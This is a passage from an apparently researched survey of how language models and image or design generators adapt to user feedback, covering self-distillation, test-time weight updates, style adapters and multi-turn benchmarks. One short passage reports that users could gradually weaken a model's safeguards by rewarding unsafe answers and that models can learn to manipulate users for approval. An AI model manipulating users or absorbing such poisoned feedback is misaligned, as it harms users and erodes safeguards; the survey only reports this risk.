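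An unrelated reply should change the model little. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the signals for the email were close to zero. Replies that add a new detail are harder to handle. When the organiser mentions that children are welcome, the draft looks worse in hindsight, though the model could not have known about the children. A wish that applies to only one occasion can therefore affect the model's weights.

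Kleine Buening and colleagues first used the method to improve models for everyone. They trained on 14,000 *WildFeedback* conversations, which contain about 50,000 user replies. They then repeated the training with the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
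|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

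Apart from the smaller model's large gain on AlpacaEval, the changes were modest, and two other models gained less than two points on every test. The improvement did not come from copying ChatGPT, because when Qwen3-4B learned to imitate the answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

### Adapting the weights to one person

The gains were much larger when a model learned from a single simulated user. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. Its summaries beat the untrained model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. The model updated its weights once for every 16 replies, so it had made only about three updates after 50 interactions. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, an untrained one that had the user's full preferences in its prompt.

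Kleine Buening and colleagues also had the user switch, after 250 interactions, to wanting the opposite style, detailed and professional. The model soon reversed what it had learned and adopted the new style. In a further test, Qwen3-8B learned three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise and little formatting. It kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. These preferences are easy to combine, however, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would handle a user who wants jokes in invitations but not in letters.

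Real people would probably teach the model more slowly than the simulated user, which commented only on style and did so after every answer. If only 26.5% of real messages contain feedback, as in Jin and colleagues' count, collecting 50 replies with feedback would take about 190 messages, and many of those 50 would concern facts or content instead of style. The same language model played the user and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect that model's version of a casual style.

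Self-distillation adds little within one conversation, because the model can already read the organiser's remarks in the transcript. It would help her only in later sessions.

### Does the signal measure what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical link between their signal and the user's satisfaction. If $r(x,y)$ is the user's hidden reward for answer $y$, then the signals for all the answer's tokens, added up and averaged over the user's possible replies, come to

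$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\sum_i A_i\Big] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

This result depends on two assumptions that the researchers call idealized. The first is that the probability of a user choosing a particular next message rises exponentially with the reward it brings them. The second is that a model that sees the reply updates its answer exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Language models often update by the wrong amount, as the coin-flip tests showed, and a tired user may choose words less carefully than the first assumption requires.

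The last term also weakens the link between the signal and the quality of the answer, because $Z(x,y)$ depends on the answer too. It averages the exponential of the reward over the replies that users usually give to such a request. Suppose one draft is worth a point more to the user than another, whatever she says next. Then $\log Z$ is also a point higher for that draft, so the two drafts get the same signal. Even under these assumptions, a higher signal does not always mean a better answer. The case for the method therefore rests more on its test results than on this derivation.

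### Changing the model in the middle of a conversation

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, update the model after every rejected answer, before it tries again. Their algorithm, ROSA, reduces the user's reaction to a reward of +1 or −1. If the user rejects answer $y_k$, the algorithm sets a lower target for its probability:

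$$\tilde{\pi}(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)\, e^{-1/\beta}}{1 - (1 - e^{-1/\beta})\,\pi(y_k \mid x)}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how cautious the update is. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that had a probability of 0.40 gets a target of about 0.20, and every other answer becomes about a third more likely. ROSA then calculates one small change that should bring the model close to this target. It applies the change either to a small add-on to the last layer, which has about 0.002% as many parameters as the model, or to the final hidden state, much as in activation steering.

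Most of the tests used problems with checkable answers. The model had up to ten attempts and received a message such as "Wrong answer, please rethink" after each failure. On competition mathematics, ROSA raised the share of problems solved from 25.0% to 50.2% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, from 55.8% to 65.8% for one with 8 billion, and from 76.4% to 87.8% for one with 32 billion. Gains in coding were smaller, about four points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

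Part of ROSA's benefit may come from reducing the influence of earlier failed attempts in the transcript. In one comparison, the smallest model solved 36.4% of problems when it wrote ten separate answers to each and a selection step picked the best, compared with 26.0% in conversation without ROSA. The feedback in these tests also contains almost no information beyond the rejection. A real user who explains what is wrong gives the model more information in the transcript, which leaves less for a weight update to add.

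ROSA has also been tested on preferences, where an 8-billion-parameter model's average fit with ALOE's simulated users rose from 3.78 to 4.40. On MT-Bench's open-ended questions, the smallest model's score rose from 60 to 76 out of 100, but GPT-5.2 provided both the rewards during the conversation and the final score.

Wei and colleagues prove that each exact update brings the model closer to the answers a user would accept, provided the user rejects only unacceptable ones. The guaranteed progress is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer. This guarantee is useful when a model keeps repeating the same short mistake, but it means very little for a long invitation, because any particular wording has a probability close to zero. Rejections also do not show which of several acceptable answers the user would like best. The party organiser's comment "too jolly"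 would be converted to −1, leaving the reason for her complaint only in the transcript.

### Choosing from ready-made styles

The organiser's request to bring back the jokes is a problem for any method that has just trained the model to leave them out. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each style in advance and switching between them. The main model stays fixed.

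The adapters learn through a version of self-distillation. An adapter generates an answer, and a critic or simulated user reacts to it. The original model is then given the reaction and a description of the intended style, and calculates a probability for each possible next token at every point in the answer. The adapter learns to match these probabilities without seeing the reaction or the description. Answers that need no correction have no effect on training, which keeps the adapter from changing what already works.

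Before each answer, a small classifier uses the conversation so far to choose an adapter. For single requests, the styles are warm or impersonal and concise or thorough, and the system can combine two, such as warm and concise. For tutoring, one adapter explains directly and the other asks guiding questions. If the classifier detects no clear preference, the system uses the unmodified model.

Shen and colleagues report that the method suits users better than prompting the model with a style description, and that the system can switch adapters when a preference changes during a conversation. Language models judged the fit, and in tutoring they also played the students. The main limitation is that the list of styles is fixed, so a user who wants dry humour but no puns gets the closest available style, even if she explains the difference repeatedly.

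### What updating costs and how to undo it

These methods differ most in how soon one person benefits and how easily they can take back what the model has learned.

| Method | What a new user must provide | Main extra cost | How to reverse a learned preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI | Earlier conversations for a persona | Large-scale training beforehand | Edit the persona |
| Self-distillation for one user | About 50 replies in simulation | One more pass over each answer, plus weight updates | Give opposite feedback or restore older weights |
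| ROSA | One rejected answer | About twice the time per turn | Reset the small update |
| Ready-made adapters | A request that reveals a preference | Training the adapters and classifier beforehand | Switch adapters at the next answer |

ROSA takes longer because it has to calculate the update. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this took 28 seconds per turn, on top of 31 seconds for writing the answer, and raised peak memory use from 52 to 59 gigabytes. Wei and colleagues suggest doing the calculation while the user reads, although a user who replies quickly would still have to wait.

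Storage becomes a problem when updates are kept for each user. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, too much to store for millions of users. ROSA's add-on would need only about 320 kilobytes. But Wei and colleagues discard it after every problem, so their results do not show whether such a small update could hold a person's preferences for months.

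Forgetting was not a serious problem in these experiments. After ten consecutive ROSA updates, a small model scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 51.0% before. Self-distillation on real conversations also preserved most general abilities, with small losses in mathematics and coding in some runs. Neither experiment covered years of updates from someone whose wishes sometimes conflict.

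Reversing a preference is a bigger problem. The simulated user who changed style at interaction 250 kept objecting until the model adapted. A real user may say "put the jokes back" once and expect that to be enough. The request works immediately within the conversation because it is in the model's context, but weights trained to avoid jokes may still make them less likely in later drafts.

Feedback can also teach a model things it should not learn. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". A user could gradually weaken the model's safeguards by rewarding misleading or unsafe answers over many conversations. In real logs, users already praise some improper answers, and models can also learn to manipulate users for their approval. If the model is shared, one person's feedback can affect everyone who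 uses it. Keeping separate weights for each user confines the damage to that person's assistant but does not prevent it.

As precautions, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation system to remove some conversations and told the models that wrote the preferred answers to keep those answers safe. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback when it looks back at an answer, but they don't report testing this.

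## How do image and design generators adapt over several rounds?

Suppose the party organiser also wants a poster, so she types "a street party in summer" and gets a crowded photograph under a bright blue sky. She sees at once that it is wrong, though she could not have said beforehand that she wanted a loose watercolour with long evening shadows. People often recognise the picture they want only when they see it, so their feedback tends to be a click on the best of several pictures or a remark about one part, such as "the sky is too harsh".

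A poster has a style, a palette, a layout, lighting and dozens of objects, but the user reacts to only one or two of them. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. In most of the systems described here, the generator receives only the current prompt, so another program has to turn the user's reactions into a better prompt.

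### Picking one column out of four

Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, built an agent called PASTA that learns from choices. The user writes a short prompt, and then each of five rounds goes as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads the session so far and writes 25 expanded versions of the prompt. They fall into five categories, such as rewording the prompt, adding detail, or varying something specific to it, like the breed of a dog.
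2. A value function, which is a smaller trained model, scores each expansion. PASTA keeps the best four, with at most one from each category.
3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes four pictures from each of the four expansions.
4. The user sees the 16 pictures in four columns, without the expanded prompts, and picks the column with the picture closest to what they had in mind.

The value function estimates how satisfied the user will be at the end of the session if PASTA shows a given expansion now. Because training gives a reward only for the last round, pictures that the user doesn't much like can still have a high value early on, if the choice among them leads to better pictures later. The value of a set $P$ of four expansions, given the session $h$, is the average of their separate values:

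$$q(h, P) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{p \in P} f(h, p)$$

Averaging saves a lot of computation because PASTA only has to score 25 expansions and sort them, instead of scoring every possible set of four. Without the rule about categories, there would be 12,650 such sets. But the formula scores each expansion separately, while what a user's choice reveals depends on how the four differ. The rule about categories partly makes up for this.

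The researchers collected training data from about 100 paid raters, who completed more than 7,000 five-round sessions in which the system selected expansions at random. They then built a simulated user based on the assumption that everyone belongs to one of several hidden types. Each type has its own way of scoring a picture for a given prompt, and is more likely to pick a column with a higher score. The raters weren't labelled by type, so training alternates between estimating which type best explains a set of choices and adjusting the types to fit those choices. The simulated user's predictions improved as types were added, up to about 16, and it reached roughly 70% accuracy on the raters' choices. Some types clearly favoured certain subjects, such as animals or food.

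The simulated user produced over 30,000 further sessions. Nabati and colleagues trained PASTA on the human sessions, on the simulated ones, and on both. New raters then compared each round's pictures with the previous round's, rating them better, worse or about the same. The version trained on human sessions beat the untrained Gemini model. The version trained only on simulated sessions did slightly worse than the untrained model, but the version trained on both did best. So the simulated user seems to misrepresent how people choose, but its sessions still help when combined with real ones. The version trained on human sessions also relied partly on the simulated user, which supplied the satisfaction scores for those sessions.

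When raters compared only the final pictures, PASTA achieved an 85% relative improvement over the untrained model. With Flux.1, an image generator not used in PASTA's training, the improvement was 20%. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how often raters preferred PASTA's pictures.

The simulated user keeps the same type for the whole session, and its choices do not depend on what it saw earlier, so it does not represent people who tire of a style or ask for something they had rejected.

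### Working out what a click was about

Clicking on a picture selects the whole picture, even if the user likes only part of it. If a user picks one poster for its layout and another for its colours, and the layouts are opposites, her clicks seem to contradict each other. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) relies on a language model to resolve such apparent contradictions. Its system, APPO, keeps the prompts behind the pictures that the user picked, rewrites others to be more like them, and adds new ones for variety.

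Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, argue that language models handle such conflicts badly, and use counting instead. Their system labels every picture with values from a fixed list of visual features, such as style, composition and texture. The user marks each picture as liked or disliked. For a value such as "watercolour", the system counts the liked ($A$) and disliked ($B$) pictures that have it, and the liked ($C$) and disliked ($D$) pictures that don't, and calculates the odds ratio:

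$$\text{OR} = \frac{A \times D}{B \times C}$$

Suppose the organiser sees eight posters, four watercolours and four photographs, and half of each kind have warm colours. She likes three watercolours and one photograph. Every count starts at 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so the odds ratio is (4 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 4 for watercolour and ¼ for photographs. The system chooses styles for the next round in proportion to these ratios, which makes watercolour 94% likely. If two of the four posters she liked are warm and two are cool, the ratio for warm colours is 1, so the system has learned her preference in style but not yet in colour.

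The system adds up the counts over the rounds, giving little weight to rounds in which almost all or almost none of the pictures had the value in question. It settles broad matters such as style first, then composition and colour, and finally details such as texture.

In one test, 15 participants each tried to reproduce ten target pictures by clicking, in sessions of up to 15 rounds. With this system, they needed an average of 11.20 rounds, compared with 13.93 with APPO, and their final pictures were closer to the targets. Without the coarse-to-fine order, the average rose to 14.63 rounds. Participants also needed fewer rounds than with APPO when they followed their own ideas instead of a target.

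However, the researchers told participants not to change their preferences or pick a picture for a single appealing detail, although real users do both. The system would probably be slow to follow someone who changed their mind, because it gives old clicks as much weight as new ones. Its list of features is also fixed, so users can't steer towards a look that no feature describes.

When a user has a longer record of choices, a system can describe their taste as a set of weights. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, condense about 500 visual attributes into 50 dimensions and score every picture on each of them. A user's reward for a picture is a weighted sum of its scores. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the weights to the user's past choices between pairs of pictures. It correctly predicted about 77% of real users' new choices. For users with 31 to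 60 recorded choices, it predicted 77.1%, compared with 69.3% when all users shared the same weights.

To make a picture for a particular user, the system adjusts the generator's random starting noise to raise the predicted reward. The resulting pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with pictures from the same generator without personalization. This method would suit someone who makes pictures regularly better than someone who needs one poster.

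### Asking with pictures

A system can also ask about parts of a picture that the user hasn't mentioned. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe an early version in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*. A language model lists what the picture might contain and gives each item a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast, it might put the chance of a fork at 35%, though the user never mentioned one. The system asks about items that are both uncertain and important, and offers clickable answers. Users can also correct the list directly.

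In Adaptive Prompt Elicitation (APE), users answer questions by choosing pictures. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the example of a woman who wants an app icon for her hiking club. To find out what the main element should be, APE shows her a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. It generates all the options from the same random noise, so they differ mainly in the feature the question is about. APE picks the question with the highest product of entropy and feature importance. Each answer adds a line to a list of requirements. The user can edit this list, and a language model turns it into a prompt.

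In one study, 128 people spent up to 15 minutes creating images from their own ideas, such as a logo, a poster or a room. Half used APE and half wrote their own prompts. APE's users rated the match between the images and their intentions 19.8% higher (21.84 against 18.23, on a scale from 4 to 28). One of them started with a short description of a bedroom and, six pictures later, had a 160-word prompt that specified pastel murals and a stone fireplace surround.

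As with CAPE, asking questions seems to have mattered more than choosing the best ones. In tests with simulated users and professional design tasks, images from the original prompt scored 0.47 on one measure of similarity to the target picture. The score rose to 0.60 when a language model chose the questions itself, and to 0.61 when APE's method selected them. In the human study, participants called only 53% of APE's questions useful.

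### Revising a whole room after a few remarks

Noh, Lee and Kang (2026), in *PreferenceScene*, work with 3D models of furnished rooms, where users comment in their own words. Their system keeps a written plan with one value for each design attribute, such as "pale oak planks" for the floor. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and a short description of the person. For each visible aspect of the room, it writes twelve possible values: six that this person would probably like and six other common ones. It then chooses a first plan.
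2. The system builds the room, with a separate part for every value in the plan.
3. The user looks at pictures of the room, comments on it in a few sentences and gives it a score from 1 to 10.
4. The language model reads all the feedback so far, along with a description of what each room actually contained. It infers the taste behind the remarks and writes the whole plan again, including the parts that nobody mentioned. It can add a new value if none of the twelve fits.

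For example, if the user says the room feels cold, the new plan may have warmer lamps and wood, even though the user mentioned neither.

For the main test, a language model simulated users with ten hidden preferences each. The request and the description of the person stated four to six of these preferences in half of the cases and only hinted at them in the other half. Another model then tried to identify the value of each attribute from pictures of the finished room. The score was the share of hidden preferences it recovered. Random guessing would score 21.4%, and rooms built to show every preference scored 89.3%.

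| Room | Some preferences stated | Preferences only hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceScene, first room | 51.9% | 37.5% |
| PreferenceScene, after three rounds of feedback | 56.6% | 49.6% |
| Best of six baselines, after three rounds | 45.6% | 43.1% |

The score rose with every round, and feedback helped most when the request revealed little about the user's preferences. In a further test on dining rooms and offices, the system used only the latest comment instead of the whole history. This lowered the final score from 56.5% to 50.1% when the request only hinted at preferences, but hardly changed it when the request stated some of them.

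The baselines are existing room generators that Noh and colleagues adapted to take feedback. The five published ones can at most choose furniture and pick wall and floor materials from a library, so they can't respond to a remark about the bedding or the lamplight. Even when given all ten preferences, they scored no more than 47.8%. Much of PreferenceScene's lead therefore comes from being able to change more of the room rather than from inferring users' preferences better. PreferenceScene scored 59.4% when given the preferences, only about three points more than it reached through feedback when the request stated some of them. In those cases, its score is limited mostly by how well it builds the room.

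In a user study, 20 people read about an invented person's taste, then compared final rooms from PreferenceScene and a baseline. They chose PreferenceScene's room as the better match for that person in 79.7% of 720 comparisons, and as the better design regardless of the person's taste in 80.8%. Because these figures are so close, participants may have judged the match partly by which room they thought was better designed.

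### Learning from a designer's edits

Some apps now generate their screens on demand, so a designer cannot check every screen before users see it. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets designers teach the generator by working on examples in Figma, a design program. The designer describes a screen, and GUIDE produces eight versions from four alternative style guides. The designer picks one version and edits it. GUIDE keeps the style guide behind that version. A language model then compares the screen before and after the edits and writes four new guides, each based on a different guess about what the designer meant by the edits. GUIDE adds the finished screen to its examples for later rounds.

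GUIDE also has a preference model, which scores how well a screen fits the project's style. After every round, the model shifts its estimate of that style towards the chosen version and away from the rejected ones. With feedback from 12 design practitioners, it eventually ranked the chosen version above a rejected one 64.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Each round involved a different screen, so easier choices may explain part of that result. On a fixed set of screens, the figure was 59.6%.

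In blind comparisons, the practitioners preferred screens from the generator they had taught over screens from the original 61.5% of the time. Eight of the 12 noticed that later screens reflected their changes, but one kept making edits that the system did not pick up.

The interviews also suggest why the preference model did not do better. It treats every choice as a judgment of style, but seven practitioners first checked whether a version had the content they had asked for. Some preferred the version that would take the least work to finish. They could choose a screen with the wrong background colour because the colour is quick to fix, and the model would then treat that colour as one they liked.

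Differences in taste make the problem even harder. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of generated screens. On average, two people agreed on only 62% of pairs. The researchers then predicted each person's choices by treating that person as a weighted mix of the others. The predictions were right 62.05% of the time when eight comparisons set the weights, and 61.12% of the time with equal weights and no comparisons. So nearly all of the accuracy came from tastes that people share, as it did with CAPE.

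### Clicks compared with words

Picking one of PASTA's four columns gives the system at most two bits of information, so a five-round session gives at most ten. An answer to one of APE's questions gives about as much information as one pick, but it concerns a known feature. A remark can convey far more. In PreferenceScene's tests, one reply mentioned four or five of the ten attributes. A remark can also give a reason, which the system can apply to other parts of the design.

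Those replies came from a simulated user who wrote three to five sentences every time, and real people write less when they can click instead. PASTA's raters could add a comment of up to 12 words, but most never did. APE's users typed their own answer to only 4.6% of its questions. Wen and colleagues note that this could be because the options were good or because typing was too much trouble.

GUIDE's practitioners, however, asked for more ways to use words. Several wanted to explain their edits in comments, or to set a rule once instead of correcting the same fault repeatedly. Six of the 12 wanted to combine parts of different versions, which they could not do by picking one. Professionals with a definite idea probably benefit more from using words than people who are still looking for an idea.

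People's descriptions of their own taste can also be incomplete. Peng and colleagues had 12 new users describe the interfaces they like and also make eight choices. For each request, a language model generated 16 screens from the written description. One program then picked the best screen using the description, and another used the choices. In comparisons among four methods, the screens picked using choices won 60.4% of the time and those picked using the description won 50.9%. Some users who had asked for minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information was useful. But the program that used choices could also draw on the judgments of the 20 earlier participants, which may explain much of its lead, since eight choices had added little before.

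Clicking may not be less tiring than writing. APE's users reported about the same workload as people who wrote their own prompts, and a few found the questions too long or wanted to skip some. The people who wrote prompts complained mainly about trying repeatedly without getting closer to what they wanted. In Wang and colleagues' study, both systems used the same kind of clicks, and participants found the one that needed fewer rounds less demanding. Rounds without progress probably tire people more than clicking or typing does.

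### What happens to the parts that nobody mentions

When a system makes a new picture from a revised prompt, anything the prompt leaves open can change. A user who asks for a softer sky may get it but lose the brass band she liked. Image editors are meant to avoid this by starting from the previous picture, but many regenerate the whole picture each time, and small errors build up.

In *ACEdit* (2026), Dorfman, Goren and colleagues gave the editor FLUX.2 Klein five edits, each followed by two instructions to keep the image as it was. Over the 15 steps, fur lost its fine texture and the colours shifted strongly. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes how areas that should stay untouched drift towards the generator's usual textures, even when each picture looks realistic. A user who compares each picture only with the one before may not notice until much of the original is gone.

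Editors also get worse at following instructions over successive edits. *AnchorEdit* (2026) reports that three editors succeeded with 95% to 98% of first edits but 45% to 57% of fifth edits. Training can reduce the drift. In *MT Forcing* (2026), one editor's score for resistance to drift fell from 4.09 to 3.03 over eight edits, while a version trained for long sessions stayed between 4.20 and 4.35.

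Dorfman and colleagues train the editor on chains of ten of its own edits, so that it learns to handle its own errors. A second model guides each result using the original picture and a single instruction that combines all those given so far, so errors from earlier edits don't affect its guidance. Combining instructions may work less well if the user reverses a decision, because the combined instruction would include both, for example, "remove the balloons" and "put the balloons back."

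This kind of training teaches a model to leave alone whatever the user has not mentioned, whereas PreferenceScene treats those parts as still open to change. If the organiser says "move the banner to the left", she surely wants the rest of the poster to stay the same, but if she says the poster feels cold, she may well welcome changes she did not ask for. In PreferenceScene's tests, the simulated users left about a third of their preferences unmentioned. The final rooms still matched 54.0% of these unmentioned preferences when the request had stated some preferences, and 43.2% when it had only hinted at them, compared with at most 44.4% and 37.6% for the baselines. Some of those matches were probably already in the first room, so the figures do not measure how often an unrequested change was an improvement.

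## How well do current models follow a user through a conversation?

The party organiser stated her wishes one at a time. If she had known them all from the start, she could have asked in one message for a short invitation that included jokes and welcomed children. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when a request is spread over several messages instead of given in one.

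One study took tasks that a program or another model could score and split each request into parts. One problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for his snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn. If the melting comes last, a model that answers early will say three hours and then have to correct itself to five, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12. The conversation ends when the model gives the right answer or the user has nothing left to add.

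The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. On average, models did 39% worse when a request was split across several messages than when it was given whole. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their performance on whole requests when all the parts were listed in a single message.

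Each conversation ran ten times, so the researchers could separate ability from reliability. If $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Splitting the request across several messages lowered the models' aptitude by 16% but raised their unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split request scored about 50 points apart. The models could often solve the split problem, but their success on a given try depended largely on chance. A user who gets a poor result may do better by starting again with everything in one message.

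Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to four behaviours. Models offer a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They build on their own earlier mistakes, so their answers grow longer. They give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in the middle. Their long replies make it harder to distinguish what the user asked for from what the model assumed. If a chatbot invents a starting time for the street party in its first draft, it may later treat that time as if the organiser had chosen it.

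### Have newer models caught up?

The strongest models in that study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including four recent ones, on 414 tasks adapted from that study. The eight averaged 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. The table shows the scores of the four recent models, with the single-message score first.

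| Model | Code | School mathematics | Database queries | Commands to software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 97% → 73% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |

The problem has nearly disappeared in code. The best model of 2025 scored 72.6% on split coding tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have helped. The other columns show no such progress, but this may be partly because the scoring was stricter. Only the final reply counted here, while a right answer at any turn counted in 2025. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the database tasks despite differing greatly in size, which suggests an obstacle in the test itself.

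Larger models also lead on longer coding work. In *UserSWE* (2026), four leading agents (models that use tools to carry out a task) had resolved between 76.4% and 81.9% of the tasks by the eighth turn. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved the most tasks in the first turn. GPT-6-Astra was last of the four through the third turn but first by the eighth. A model's performance on its first try is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will use a user's later messages.

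### What happens when the user changes the request

The user reveals more of Jay's problem over the conversation, but the problem itself never changes. Tack and colleagues distinguish revealing a detail from revising one and from switching task. To test all three without writing new answers, they built each conversation backwards from a problem with a known solution. If the original problem concerns Brooklyn, the user might first say New York and correct it later. If the original task is to book a restaurant, the user might first ask for help finding one. The last turn always restores the original problem, so the original program can still check the answer.

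The main test had two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven turns. The table gives accuracy on the original problem and at the end of the conversation.

| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
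| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 67% | 50% → 33% | 84% → 0% |

Grok's score of zero doesn't show that it lost track of every user, because the limit on tool calls may also have lowered scores. Most agents could make 100 tool calls per turn in the software test, and Tack and colleagues found that several, such as GPT 5.1, easily used them all. These agents spent nearly all their calls searching through files, and fewer than 4% running or editing code. GPT 5.1 and Mistral Large 3 also fell to zero. DeepSeek, whose score did not change, could make 200 calls per turn.

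Results for GPT 5.5 show which changes do the damage.

| Changes in the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

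Switching tasks lowers scores most in mathematics and database queries. In web search, revealing details gradually seems to do more harm, perhaps because the model starts searching before it knows what to look for. But the web search results come from only 100 questions, and the score was higher with all six changes than with the two reveals alone, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

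Revisions alone, such as a user correcting a date or a place outright, lower GPT 5.5's performance only slightly. When asked after each turn to state what the user currently wanted, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches.

People also suggest ideas and then decide against them. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user who is buying four bags considers buying two but decides not to. The right total is still $300, but models sometimes calculate it for two bags. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 55.4% without any such proposal, 49.9% when the user accepted one and 47.4% when the user rejected one. Of the new errors after a rejection, 59.6% contained the rejected idea. After four rejected proposals, average accuracy across four models was 20.8 points lower than with none, while the same number of harmless clarifications lowered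 it by 8.1 points. If the organiser considers a pirate theme aloud and then rejects it, the next draft may still include pirate details.

### Keeping to a preference from earlier on

All of these tests have right answers and concern one task at a time. A preference is different because the user may mention it once and expect it to apply much later to something else. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PrefEval, the benchmark later used to measure activation steering. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose questions for which an ordinary good answer would probably go against the preference.

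Without a reminder, most models followed fewer than 10% of stated preferences after ten turns. The reminder was a single sentence asking the model to consider the user's earlier preference. The next table shows results for three of the stronger models of the time on one topic, restaurants for travellers.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
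| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91%, so it could find the preference but usually did not do so unprompted. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped, so finding the preference had become a problem too. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. The small Qwen3 model in the steering experiments already did better without steering, though possibly after a different amount of unrelated talk.

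Surprisingly, Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when the user also stated preferences on other topics. Even a contradictory preference helped. Zhao and colleagues suspect that repeated mentions of preferences make the model attend more to all of them, which is consistent with the effect of the reminder. The contradiction test was fairly easy, however, because the preference that counted was always the later of the two.

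The order of a user's remarks can also make a model more likely to follow an outdated preference. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from visual learning to reading and later says that visual learning was an earlier choice that no longer applies. Moving this kind of remark closer to the final question raised a small Qwen model's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case.

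*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies how users convey their preferences in RealPref, a benchmark with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. A user may state a preference directly, mention it during a longer chat, hint at it through a metaphor or a rhetorical question, or reveal it through reports of good and bad experiences over several sessions. Conversation histories range from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. A language model grades free-form answers from 1 to 5 on how well they show awareness of the preference, fit it and help the user.

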